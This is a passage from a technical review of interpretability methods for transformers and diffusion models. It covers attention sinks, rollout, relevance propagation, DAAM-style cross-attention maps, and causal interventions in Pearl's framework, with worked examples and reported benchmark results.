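How sinks form is less clear. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that in Llama-2-7B the first token's vector becomes very long in the same early layer where attention to it jumps. The paper treats the long vector as the trigger, though the timing alone doesn't establish that. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies several components that produce the sink in GPT-2, but each is missing from some other models that still have sinks, so there is probably no single mechanism.

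Attention sinks can also appear outside the first column of a map, so ignoring that column doesn't exclude them all. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes weaker sinks that arise in the middle layers of models from 11 families, and some of these sinks last for only a few layers. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the sinks in the translation model NLLB-200 are language tags and punctuation marks. In diffusion language models, which write text through repeated denoising steps, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that sinks often move from one step to the next. Those models still performed well when the researchers masked the sinks, unlike Llama-2 without its first tokens.

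### Background patches as storage

Vision transformers treat patches of an image as tokens, and many of their attention maps have bright spots in empty background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced the spots to patches with unusually long vectors (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023). In the largest version of the model DINOv2, about 2% of patches had such vectors. The long vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly in patches that looked much like their neighbours.

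To find out what the long vectors contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on individual patch vectors. A classifier could identify a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary vector but only 22.8% from a long one. The long vectors were far better for identifying the subject of the whole image, with 79.1% accuracy on a dataset of aircraft types, compared with 17.1% for ordinary vectors. The model had apparently replaced the content of uninformative patches with information about the whole image. Attention to a patch of blank sky can therefore matter a great deal to the output even when the sky itself is irrelevant.

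Adding a few blank tokens, called registers, gave the model another place to store information. Models trained with registers no longer produced the long patch vectors, and their attention maps became smoother. On one benchmark, a method that finds objects from the model's features improved from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP (38.8 to 37.1).

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds registers to trained models without retraining them. It shows that a single constructed token can reproduce most of what four trained registers contribute to other tokens, and suggests that registers may mainly hold large activations. That would make them more like the sinks in language models than a store of varied information.

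### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace attention in later layers back to the original words. Rollout averages the weights over the heads in each layer, mixes in the residual stream in equal parts, and multiplies the layers together:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I, and rollout = A_L ··· A₂ A₁

W is a layer's matrix of averaged weights, and I is the identity matrix, which represents each position keeping its own vector. The made-up example below has two layers and three positions. In the first layer, "key" and the classification token attend only to themselves.

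| | "key" | "cabinets" | Classification token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: weights at "cabinets" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| With the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Layer 2: weights at the classification token | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| With the residual stream | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Rollout at the classification token | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The word "key" receives 0.05 directly and 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 through the position of "cabinets". The second layer's map gives "cabinets" eight times the weight of "key", but rollout gives them about the same weight. Without the residual stream, the result would be 0.82 for "key" and 0.08 for "cabinets". Rollout assumes an equal mix of attention and the residual stream, and in this example that assumption affects the result more than anything in the attention maps.

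In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with word importance from 0.29 to 0.71, but the first layer's raw weights had already reached 0.69. For a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, the correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 to 0.13.

Rollout corrects for mixing but leaves out the values and the MLPs. It may also make the problem of sinks worse. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models that mask later tokens, rollout favours the start of the text, because every later position can draw on it. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model, rollout scored 23.1 for average precision on a question-answering benchmark, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own perturbation method. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method, but by "influence" it means only what rollout computes, not what happens to the model's hidden states.

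### Gradient-weighted relevance

Rollout also produces the same map for every possible answer. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is identical to the map for "cat". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, replaced each layer's matrix with

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

∇A measures how much a slight increase in each attention weight would change the score for a chosen class. R is a relevance score that the method passes back from the output. ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. Multiplying the layers' matrices together, as in rollout, then gives a map for that class.

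The gradient helps because a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. The gradient for one attention weight is the dot product of that position's value vector with the direction that would raise the class score. This product is near zero for an attention sink with a tiny value vector, and for a position with a large value vector that the rest of the network doesn't use.

Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on an image classifier by masking pixels in order of relevance and averaging the classifier's accuracy as the masked share of the image rose from 10% to 90%. They also checked how well each map matched the object's outline.

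| Map | Accuracy, most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Pixels matching the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 24.0% | 45.6% | 67.8% |
| Rollout | 20.1% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 17.0% | 54.2% | 79.7% |

The advantage over rollout is fairly small in the masking tests. It is clearer in the outline tests, but these mainly test plausibility, since a classifier may rely on the water around a boat. A version that used only the last layer scored 18.0% in the first test, so combining the layers adds little. Setting negative results to zero also hides evidence against the chosen class.

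Three months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) published a simpler version in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. It multiplies the gradient by the attention weight itself, so it no longer needs separate relevance scores. They also added rules for cross-attention, so the method can be used on models that combine text and images.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

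The relevance scores in the 2020 method come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which is also used alone as an explanation method. LRP passes the output score back through the network, keeping the total constant at each layer. Where a layer adds several inputs, each input gets a share in proportion to its contribution. Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies weights by values, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit for a product.

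You et al. compared two ways to divide relevance between attention weights and values. AttnLRP gives half to each, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the values.

Splitting credit equally between the two factors of each product makes the explanation depend on the order of multiplication. With inputs of 2, 3 and 4, the product is 24. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Yet the function is the same, and setting any input to zero removes the whole 24. You et al. found the same problem in two small image classifiers that computed the same function in a different order. The correlation between their AttnLRP scores was only 0.79.

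They then compared the methods on BERT, using leave-one-out scores as the reference. The table also shows a separation score, which measures how much higher the model's output stays when the least relevant words are removed first than when the most relevant words are removed first.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Separation, SST | Separation, IMDB |
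|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On the short texts of SST, CP-LRP matched leave-one-out, which measures the effect of removing each word, much better than AttnLRP did, even though CP-LRP ignores how the model computes its attention weights. You et al. attribute this to errors in passing relevance through the softmax, especially in the middle and later layers. On longer film reviews, the two methods performed almost equally well.

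But leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. On IMDB, both kinds of LRP separated important from unimportant words about twice as well as leave-one-out did. One likely reason is redundancy, as in Serrano and Smith's removal of single weights. So a low correlation with leave-one-out is weaker evidence against a method than it appears.

### What the mathematics shows

For a simple enough model, it is possible to write down exactly how attention differs from other explanations. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a text classifier with one attention layer and a linear output, but no residual stream or MLP. With a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding of token t is

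∇f = αₜ [ W_Vᵀ wᵀ + (1/√d) · w(vₜ − v̄) · W_Kᵀ q ]

Here w is the output layer, vₜ is the token's value and v̄ is the attention-weighted average of the values. W_K is the key matrix, q is the query of the classification token, and d is the dimension of a key. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the token's value. The second is the effect of changing how much attention the token gets, which matters only if its value differs from the average in a way that affects the output.

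The attention weight αₜ multiplies both terms, so attention and gradients should be somewhat correlated in such a model. But the other quantities determine the sign of the effect. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

Lopardo and colleagues also analysed LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For a long text in which no word repeats, LIME's score for a word is approximately

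1.5 · w(αₜvₜ − αₜ′vₜ′)

where the primes refer to an unknown-word token in the same place. If w·vₜ is zero, the word's own part of the score is zero however much attention it gets. A word with a weight of 0.1 and w·vₜ = −4 contributes −0.4 before the factor of 1.5. LIME's score also depends on the replacement token, so it would change if the researchers chose a different one.

They conclude that gradients and LIME offer more useful insights than attention alone. That seems right for this model, where gradients and LIME account for the output layer and attention doesn't. They caution that the link between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper networks.

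LIME assumes that a prediction is roughly a sum of separate word scores. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) question that assumption for transformers in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. An additive model gives each word a score and outputs the sum of the scores plus a constant, so if "perfect" has a score of 1.5, writing it three times adds 4.5. In a transformer, the attention weights add up to 1, so a head applied to "perfect perfect perfect" averages three identical values and gets the same vector as for one "perfect". The later layers then receive the same input and give the same output. Leemann and colleagues use this to prove that no transformer, whatever its depth, can represent an additive model except in trivial cases.

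The proof leaves out information about word positions, which real models have, and a fixed special token at the start would also shift the average a little with each repetition, so the experiments are important. Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words whose scores added up, then trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on them. The trained models' outputs stayed almost constant as "perfect" was repeated, but ordinary fully connected networks learned the additive pattern reasonably well.

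SLALOM, an alternative to additive models, gives each word a value v, its effect when it stands alone, and an importance s, which determines how much it counts beside other words. The output is the average of the values, weighted by the softmax of the importances. In a made-up example, "perfect" has v = 2 and s = 1, while "the" has v = 0.5 and s = −2. Together they give 0.953 × 2 + 0.047 × 0.5 = 1.93, whereas an additive model would give 2.5. The two scores resemble the split between attention weight and projected value inside a head, although SLALOM's scores come only from the model's inputs and outputs.

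When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from a text, SLALOM predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the next best method. But SLALOM's combined score only tied on average with SHAP, a widely used additive method, in a test of how well each method ranked words for deletion. A single score per word can evidently rank words usefully even when adding up the scores gives the wrong output.

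## What do attention maps reveal about how a diffusion model makes an image?

Attention maps can show where in an image a diffusion model is placing the object that a word names, sometimes before a person could see anything there. They are much weaker evidence about why the object appears or fails to appear. Researchers have mostly tested these maps by comparing them with the outlines of objects. The best-known method for producing them is DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), which Tang, Liu and colleagues introduced in *What the DAAM* (2022).

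### How DAAM draws a map for a word

Tang and colleagues used cross-attention weights as a substitute for directly measuring which parts of an image each word in the prompt influences most. Computing gradients would have required a separate backward pass for every pixel, through every denoising step. Changing the prompt slightly and comparing the results didn't work because, in their pilot experiments, even minor changes gave very different images.

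DAAM has four steps:

1. While Stable Diffusion 2.0 generates an image, DAAM records how much weight each image position gives to the word, in every head, layer and denoising step.
2. It enlarges all of these maps to the size of the finished image.
3. It adds the enlarged maps together, which gives a total D(x, y) for each pixel.
4. To get an outline, it keeps the pixels where D(x, y) ≥ τ · max D, with τ between 0 and 1.

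If the largest total for "cat" is 200 and τ is 0.4, the outline contains every pixel with a total of at least 80. A word whose largest total is only 5 also gets an outline, which contains every pixel with a total of at least 2. The outline therefore doesn't show how much attention the word received overall. Tang and colleagues rescale their heat maps in a similar way, and caution that a comma whose map looks bright received little attention in absolute terms.

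### Comparing the maps with objects and with people's judgement

For the main test, Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from captions in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 100 more from captions with the nouns randomly swapped. Annotators outlined by hand every object that a countable noun in the caption named. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If an object covers 100 pixels, the map covers 120 and they share 80, the IoU is 80/140, or 57%. The table gives the mean IoU in percent.

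| Method | COCO captions, 80 standard classes | COCO captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 standard classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former, trained on outlines of the 80 classes | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg, trained on outlines and phrases | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| STEGO, trained without outlines | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
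| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

DAAM did far better than a baseline that marked the whole image, although nobody had trained Stable Diffusion to outline objects. It also worked well on the swapped captions, so it doesn't depend on familiar scenes. The comparison with STEGO is less impressive than it looks, because only DAAM had the prompt.

Words like "running" have no clear boundary to outline, so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate how well the highlighting reflected each word. Three people rated each of 2,800 word-image pairs, 200 from each of 14 parts of speech. After dropping any pair that a rater found too abstract, they had enough ratings for six parts of speech. Nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged close to "good", while numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues concede that a map for "quickly" might suit "running"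 just as well, and say that the ratings were meant to establish plausibility.

### Missing animals and spreading adjectives

Tang and colleagues used the maps to study two common failures. In one, Stable Diffusion often drew only one of the objects in a prompt such as "a giraffe and a zebra". Across 1,000 prompts of this form, it drew both objects 52% of the time when they belonged to the same category and 61% of the time when they didn't. The maps for the two words overlapped more when the objects were related, with an average IoU of 46.7%, compared with 22.9% for unrelated pairs. Both objects appeared in 71.7% to 77.5% of images with low overlap and in 9.8% to 36% of images with high overlap.

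The overlapping attention may have merged the two animals, and Tang and colleagues describe the pattern as entanglement. But the overlap could also be a result of the merger. If the picture contains a single striped animal with a long neck, both words can match only that animal.

The second failure concerns adjectives, whose maps tended to extend further than those of the nouns they described. On average, an adjective's map covered 77.6% of its noun's map, while the noun's map covered only 62.4% of the adjective's. To test whether this affected the image, Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" and "wooden" while holding all the cross-attention maps fixed, a technique borrowed from image editing. Although the adjective described the shovel, the shed turned grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden".

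This is good evidence that adjectives affect more than their nouns, but we learn less from it about the maps. Since the maps were identical in all three versions, they can't account for the difference between a grey shed and a wooden one. That difference came from the content of the word vectors, and the text encoder may already have mixed "wooden" into the vector for "shed".

### Concept tokens in diffusion transformers

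In a U-Net, the prompt's vectors stay the same from layer to layer, so a researcher can pass a word that isn't in the prompt through the same key matrices and draw a map for it. *BiasMap* (2025) does this with a method called OVAM. With joint attention, the prompt's vectors change from layer to layer, so a new word would have to go through the whole network with them, and adding it to the prompt would change the picture.

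ConceptAttention (Helbling et al.) gets around this by adding tokens that take in information from the image without affecting it. The user picks one-token concepts, such as "cat" and "sky", and the text encoder turns each into a vector. In every joint attention layer with separate text and image streams, the concept tokens use the prompt's query, key and value matrices. They attend to the image patches and to one another, but the image patches and prompt tokens don't attend to them. Each concept token also passes through the layer's text MLP, so its vector is updated much as a prompt token's would be.

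The map doesn't use attention weights. In each layer, attention gives each image patch an output vector o_x and each concept an output vector o_c. The score for a patch and a concept is

score(x, c) = softmax over concepts of (o_x · o_c)

and the final map averages these scores over several layers. A patch scores highly for "cat" if attention gave it an output similar to the one it gave the "cat" token.

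Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on real photographs with known object outlines. They added noise to each photograph, ran it through the fastest version of FLUX.1, and compared concepts such as "dog" with background words such as "grass" and "sky". Adding a medium amount of noise worked better than adding very little. The table gives the mean IoU in percent.

| Map | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class per image | PascalVOC, including several classes |
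|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Raw cross-attention | FLUX.1 | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | not reported |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, which use the same model. The gap between ConceptAttention and DAAM also reflects the difference between FLUX and the older U-Nets, and DAAM's score on ImageNet-Segmentation varies by 17 points depending on the U-Net. When Helbling and colleagues compared patches and concepts by their value vectors instead of their outputs, the score on that dataset fell to 29.7. So neither the weights nor the values alone locate objects as well as the two combined, which fits what Kobayashi and colleagues found in language models.

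### Choosing among heads and layers

DAAM adds the attention maps from all heads together, although the heads behave differently. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, tried using only the relevant heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads. They identified these heads with an earlier method that gives each head one word from each of 34 concepts while the model generates random images, and counts how often the head attends most to each concept. They then averaged the maps of the 30 heads with the highest counts for animals.

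On 100 images of ten kinds of animal, the 30 most relevant heads gave a mean IoU of 77.7%, compared with 75.4% for DAAM, which uses all heads, and 61.7% for the 30 least relevant heads. The comparison with the least relevant heads is more informative because it shows that heads differ in how well they locate an animal. The gain over DAAM is small and depends on the number of heads used. The score was 70.0% with 20 heads and 74.1% with 40, both below DAAM at the same threshold. Park and colleagues chose 30 using the same animal benchmark, and the outlines used for scoring came from another model, not people.

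In one example, the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk" led the model to draw both a rodent and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both. The map from the attention heads chosen for animals covered only the rodent, and the map from 30 heads chosen for electronics covered only the device. A designer looking at these maps would learn that the model had used both senses of "mouse", and could write "computer mouse" instead.

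The alignment between words and regions also varies by layer. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found it especially strong in layer 9 of a diffusion transformer, where individual heads attend to different parts of the same object. Helbling and colleagues got their best results by combining all the layers they studied. *AnchorDiff* (2026) uses attention between concepts and image patches only to find a starting point on the object, then follows the attention between image patches to find the rest. An object's full shape may therefore be easier to read from the image-to-image weights, which a word's map leaves out.

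### Maps during generation

Adding up the maps from all the denoising steps also hides when the model places an object. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, recorded DAAM maps at each of 30 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, for 60 prompts with 16 random starts each. They measured each map's entropy, which is higher when the weight is spread over more positions. In their examples, the maps were broad and shifted a lot in the early steps, then settled. For "a red apple on a wooden table", the late map for "apple" was compact, while the one for "table" spread over the surface beneath the apple.

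*D-Fusion* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which early maps locate objects poorly, middle ones locate them precisely, and late ones pick out details such as a cat's face. In the video model Wan 2.1, Cole and Grierson could make out the final composition in the maps at step 2 of 15, when the video still looked like noise. They also found that the maps for "cat" and "ball" overlapped when the cat was playing with the ball, so an overlap between two maps isn't always a sign of a problem. The map for "romantic" spread over the whole scene, while the one for "kiss" gathered around the faces.

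If maps show the layout this early, they might also reveal a failure before the model finishes the picture. *D-Fusion* reports that when an image lacks a requested cat, the map for "cat" has no clear bright area. *Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same in FLUX at step 5 of 25. When a picture of a child lacked the requested building blocks, the map for the blocks was diffuse.

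Cui and colleagues trained a small convolutional network that takes only the early maps and predicts the finished image's ImageReward score, an automatic estimate of how much people would like the image. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on 5,000 new prompts.

| Denoising step (of 25) | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX.1 | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
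| 5 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

These correlations are strong, but differences between prompts may explain part of their strength. A prompt with many unusual objects is likely to give a worse picture from any starting noise, and a network could learn to recognise such prompts from their maps. That would not help it choose among ten random starts for the same prompt. In that test, the network's choices raised the average ImageReward from 0.71 to 0.82 in Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 in FLUX.

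Do the maps contain anything that the half-formed picture doesn't? In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) built a detector for missing objects in Stable Diffusion 2. Its inputs are an object's name, the object's cross-attention map, and a preview of the final image, which the model can compute at any step by removing all the noise it currently predicts. They left out one input at a time, at step 25 of 50.

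| Inputs to the detector | Failures caught | Good images left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Name and map | 62.4% | 93.8% |
| Name and preview | 74.8% | 91.2% |
| Name, map and preview | 77.0% | 93.4% |

The map is informative by itself, but it adds only about two percentage points once the detector has the preview. At the halfway point, most of the map's information about a missing object is already visible in the unfinished picture. The result could differ at step 5, where the preview is much rougher, but Betti and colleagues ran this comparison only at step 25.

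Maps may be more useful for words that name no visible object. *TextGuider* (2025) reports that when FLUX draws the requested lettering, the early map for the prompt's opening quotation mark covers the whole area where the lettering will appear, while the maps for the letters' own tokens each cover a smaller part. When this pattern is weak, FLUX is more likely to leave the lettering out. An object-mask test would have missed this because a quotation mark's influence has no outline to compare the map with.

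### Maps that follow the prompt instead of the picture

A map depends on the words as well as the image, so it can mislead anyone who reads it as a record of the layout. Yiflach, Atzmon and Chechik (2025), in *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image*, trained a classifier to tell whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another from the maps for the two objects. They obtained the maps from existing images by inversion, which works back from a finished image to the noise that would have produced it. The classifier did very well in training but failed when they used it during generation.

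To find out why, Yiflach and colleagues took an image of a dog to the left of a cat and inverted it with a prompt that said "above". The classifier predicted "above" because it had learned to detect traces of the relation word in the maps for "dog" and "cat", rather than using the animals' positions. They fixed this by training on each image twice, once with a correct prompt and once with an incorrect one, and labelling both with the true layout. The same problem could affect any network that learns from attention maps, including those that predict failures.

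*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with colours. A diffusion classifier labels an existing picture by adding noise to it, having an image generator predict that noise under several candidate prompts, and picking the prompt with the smallest error. Fathi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2 a picture of an orange carrot and a purple eggplant and drew DAAM maps for the word "carrot". With the prompt "an orange carrot and another object", the map covered the carrot. With "a purple carrot and another object", the map moved to the eggplant.

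They then used pictures with unnatural colours, and attention again went to whichever object matched the colour in the prompt. They conclude that this behaviour is intrinsic to cross-attention. A simpler explanation, which they don't test, may be that the text encoder blends "purple" into the vector for "carrot", so the eggplant's patches match that vector best.

In the pictures with natural colours, the classifier chose the named object's colour 21% of the time and the other object's colour 64% of the time. In those with unnatural colours, the figures were 62% and 34%. The noise-prediction errors also moved from the other object to the named one. Yet the balance of attention between the two objects was nearly identical in the two sets of pictures. Someone with only the attention maps would have expected the classifier to make the same mistakes in both sets.

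### What a match with an outline shows

The tests by Tang and colleagues support the claim that DAAM's maps can locate the object a word names, which is useful in itself. Tang and colleagues write that the tests prove DAAM correct as an attribution method, meaning one that finds the parts of the image that a word influenced, but the tests don't establish this. In cross-attention the queries come from the image, so patches that already look like part of a cat will tend to match the key for "cat". The map would then cover the cat even if the attention at that step contributed nothing to drawing it.

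ConceptAttention shows that a map can locate an object without showing what caused it. Its maps match the outlines best, yet its concept tokens can't influence the image, because the image patches don't attend to them. Its main test also uses existing photographs, so nothing inside FLUX could have caused the objects in them. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses a similar test with an empty prompt, so there are no prompt words whose influence a map could trace. High scores on such tests show that the model's internal vectors contain detailed information about where things are, but they don't show whether the model uses that information to draw.

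The opposite error is possible too, since image generators also have attention sinks. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that almost all the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 were text tokens. Masking them visibly changed the images but had no measurable effect on how well the images matched their prompts. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how far findings about sinks in one type of image generator apply to others.

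Xiao and Legrady tried their tool on eight people, who mostly found it helpful, but they warn that users may take the maps as proof of what caused the image. They told participants that the pictures were summaries of attention and asked them to point to specific maps or steps in their answers.

A user can see from a map that the model has interpreted "mouse" in two senses, or that "building blocks" has no clear place in the picture at step 5 and it may be worth starting again, but the map doesn't show what caused the problem. In the earlier example, the prompt "a giraffe and a zebra" produced only one animal, and the maps for both words covered it. The text encoder may have given the two words such similar vectors that the image patches responded to both in the same way. The attention layers may have sent the content of both words to the same patches, merging two animals that would otherwise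 have been separate. Or the starting noise may have favoured a single large shape, which both words then matched.

The starting noise clearly affects whether Stable Diffusion 2 draws every object in a prompt. Betti and colleagues found that when a prompt named four objects, all four appeared in only 31% of images, but for 80% of such prompts at least one of 11 random starts produced all four. These results don't show what happened to a particular giraffe, because all three explanations predict the same pair of maps. But the explanations predict different results if someone changes the word vectors, the attention weights or the noise while keeping the other two fixed.

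## How can Pearl's causal framework be applied to a neural network?

Pearl's framework describes a system as a set of variables, each determined by others through a rule, and defines what happens when someone overrides a rule. A neural network already has this form, so the framework fits it more closely than it fits a hospital ward or an economy. If a diffusion model leaves out the zebra from a prompt that names two animals, a researcher can change the word vectors, rerun the model from the same noise and see whether the zebra appears. The framework defines what this experiment measures, but researchers must still choose which parts of the network to treat as variables.

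### A forward pass as a causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables and the functions that compute them. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) divides the variables into exogenous variables, which get their values from outside the model, and endogenous variables, whose values are functions of their direct causes and, in some cases, of exogenous variables. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

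In a simple model of the weather, air pressure affects both the reading on a barometer and the chance of a storm, so the graph has an arrow from pressure to each. The intervention do(barometer = low) replaces the barometer's function with the constant "low", as if someone had pushed the needle down. The pressure stays the same, so a storm becomes no more likely. When nobody has touched the needle, a low reading is still a good predictor of storms, so P(storm | barometer = low) is higher than P(storm | do(barometer = low)).

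A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, while a soft intervention replaces the variable's function with another function. Dangal and Shakya's experiment used a soft intervention, because they added a constant to attention scores that the model still computed from the text.

In a language model, the input tokens are exogenous and every activation is endogenous. The functions are the model's code and trained weights. In the made-up attention head from the first section, changing the value at "cat" to (0, 0) was an intervention that changed the output but not the attention weights. If we instead set the key at "cat" to zeros, the weight on "cat" falls from 0.665 to 0.212 and the output moves from (0.58, 1.82) to (1.36, 1.58). Both interventions change everything downstream of the variable they set and leave everything upstream as it was.

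A diffusion model has a larger graph, with a copy of the network for each denoising step. Its exogenous variables are the prompt, the starting noise and any noise the sampler adds during denoising.

### What becomes easier and what stays hard

Much of causal inference deals with hidden confounders, which are unobserved common causes like the air pressure in the weather example. A neural network has no hidden arrows, because its code lists every input to every function. Confounding can still mislead someone who only observes activations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. An earlier layer might be causing both the activations and the refusal. Forcing the activations to a new value while leaving the earlier layer alone shows whether they affect the refusal.

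Experiments on networks also avoid most of the ethical limits on experiments with people, because deleting an attention head harms no one. Researchers can also observe the same case twice, whereas a doctor can't find out what would have happened to a patient on drug A if the same patient had taken drug B. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that the problem disappears for a language model, because researchers can run it on the same sentence under any intervention they like.

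Choosing the variables is still difficult. A medical trial usually starts with variables that already mean something, such as blood pressure. In a network, the candidates are individual neurons, attention heads, whole layers and directions in the residual stream, none of which has a meaning assigned in advance. Setting one head's output to zero is a clear operation, but to intervene on "the idea of a zebra", a researcher must first decide which numbers represent it. Saulus and colleagues note that an expert usually proposes the high-level variables and then tests them, which isn't possible for a task that nobody understands well enough, such as protein folding.

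The effect of an intervention can also be hard to interpret. A researcher has to choose which output to measure and which prompts to use. Joshi and colleagues warn that the result may partly reflect the procedure, such as where a replacement activation came from or how strongly the researcher applied it. With image generators, it may be unclear what counts as the same picture with one thing changed.

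### The three rungs

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often called the rungs of a ladder. The last column follows the classification by Joshi and colleagues.

| Rung | Question about the weather | Question about a network | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Are storms more common when the barometer is low? (Yes) | Do negative film reviews have high attention on "waste"? | Attention maps, classifiers trained on activations |
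| Intervention | Would pushing the needle down make storms more common? (No) | Does removing a head change the scores of such reviews? | Ablation, activation patching |
| Counterfactual | A storm followed yesterday's low reading. Would it have come if someone had held the needle up? (Yes) | Would this review have received a different score without that head? | Tests that also fix all the outside influences on the case |

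Evidence from one rung generally isn't enough to answer a question on a higher one. For the upper two rungs, the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) distinguishes interventions, which describe a population, from counterfactuals, which start from something that actually happened.

Attention maps belong on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder when they are used to explain a model's output, but they can answer one question about interventions on a single head. If the attention weights stay fixed, the map shows how much a change in a token's value vector changes the head's output. For example, if "cat" has a weight of 0.665 and its value vector changes by (0, −2), the head's output changes by 0.665 × (0, −2) = (0, −1.33), so there is no need to rerun the model. The effect on the model's output also depends on the rest of the network.

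Researchers often describe evidence from one rung in the language of another. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that 53.5% could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. For example, some researchers inspected a head's attention weights and then wrote that the head "performs" a task. The percentage is rough, because seven language models classified the claims, and they agreed less about the strength of the wording than Joshi and colleagues had required in advance. The scheme also treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that a classifier can extract the information. Counting a dozen such conventional phrasings as harmless lowers the figure to 47%.

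### Does rerunning a network answer a counterfactual question?

Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary activation patching reaches only the second rung of Pearl's ladder. Their example is a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what it would have written if layer 5 had held the activation it has for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method answers such counterfactual questions in three steps. Abduction uses the observed run to infer the outside factors that produced it, action replaces the activation, and prediction computes the new output with those outside factors held fixed. In their view, patching carries out only the action step, because the other two need a structural model.

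This seems too strict for a network that someone can rerun. A deterministic model's only outside factor is the prompt, which the researcher already has, so nothing is left to infer by abduction. The forward pass is the structural model, and running it with the replaced activation gives the counterfactual output for that prompt. Joshi and colleagues also express the necessity of a set of components as a counterfactual, asking whether the output on a given input would have been different with those components at zero. A single ablation on that input computes the answer. They list when patching and counterfactuals coincide as a question for further research.

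Their caution makes more sense for claims about concepts. Patching layer 5 shows what would have happened with a different vector there, but not what would have happened if the model had "thought of a different place", because the vector may also carry other information and no agreed structural model includes "place" as a variable.

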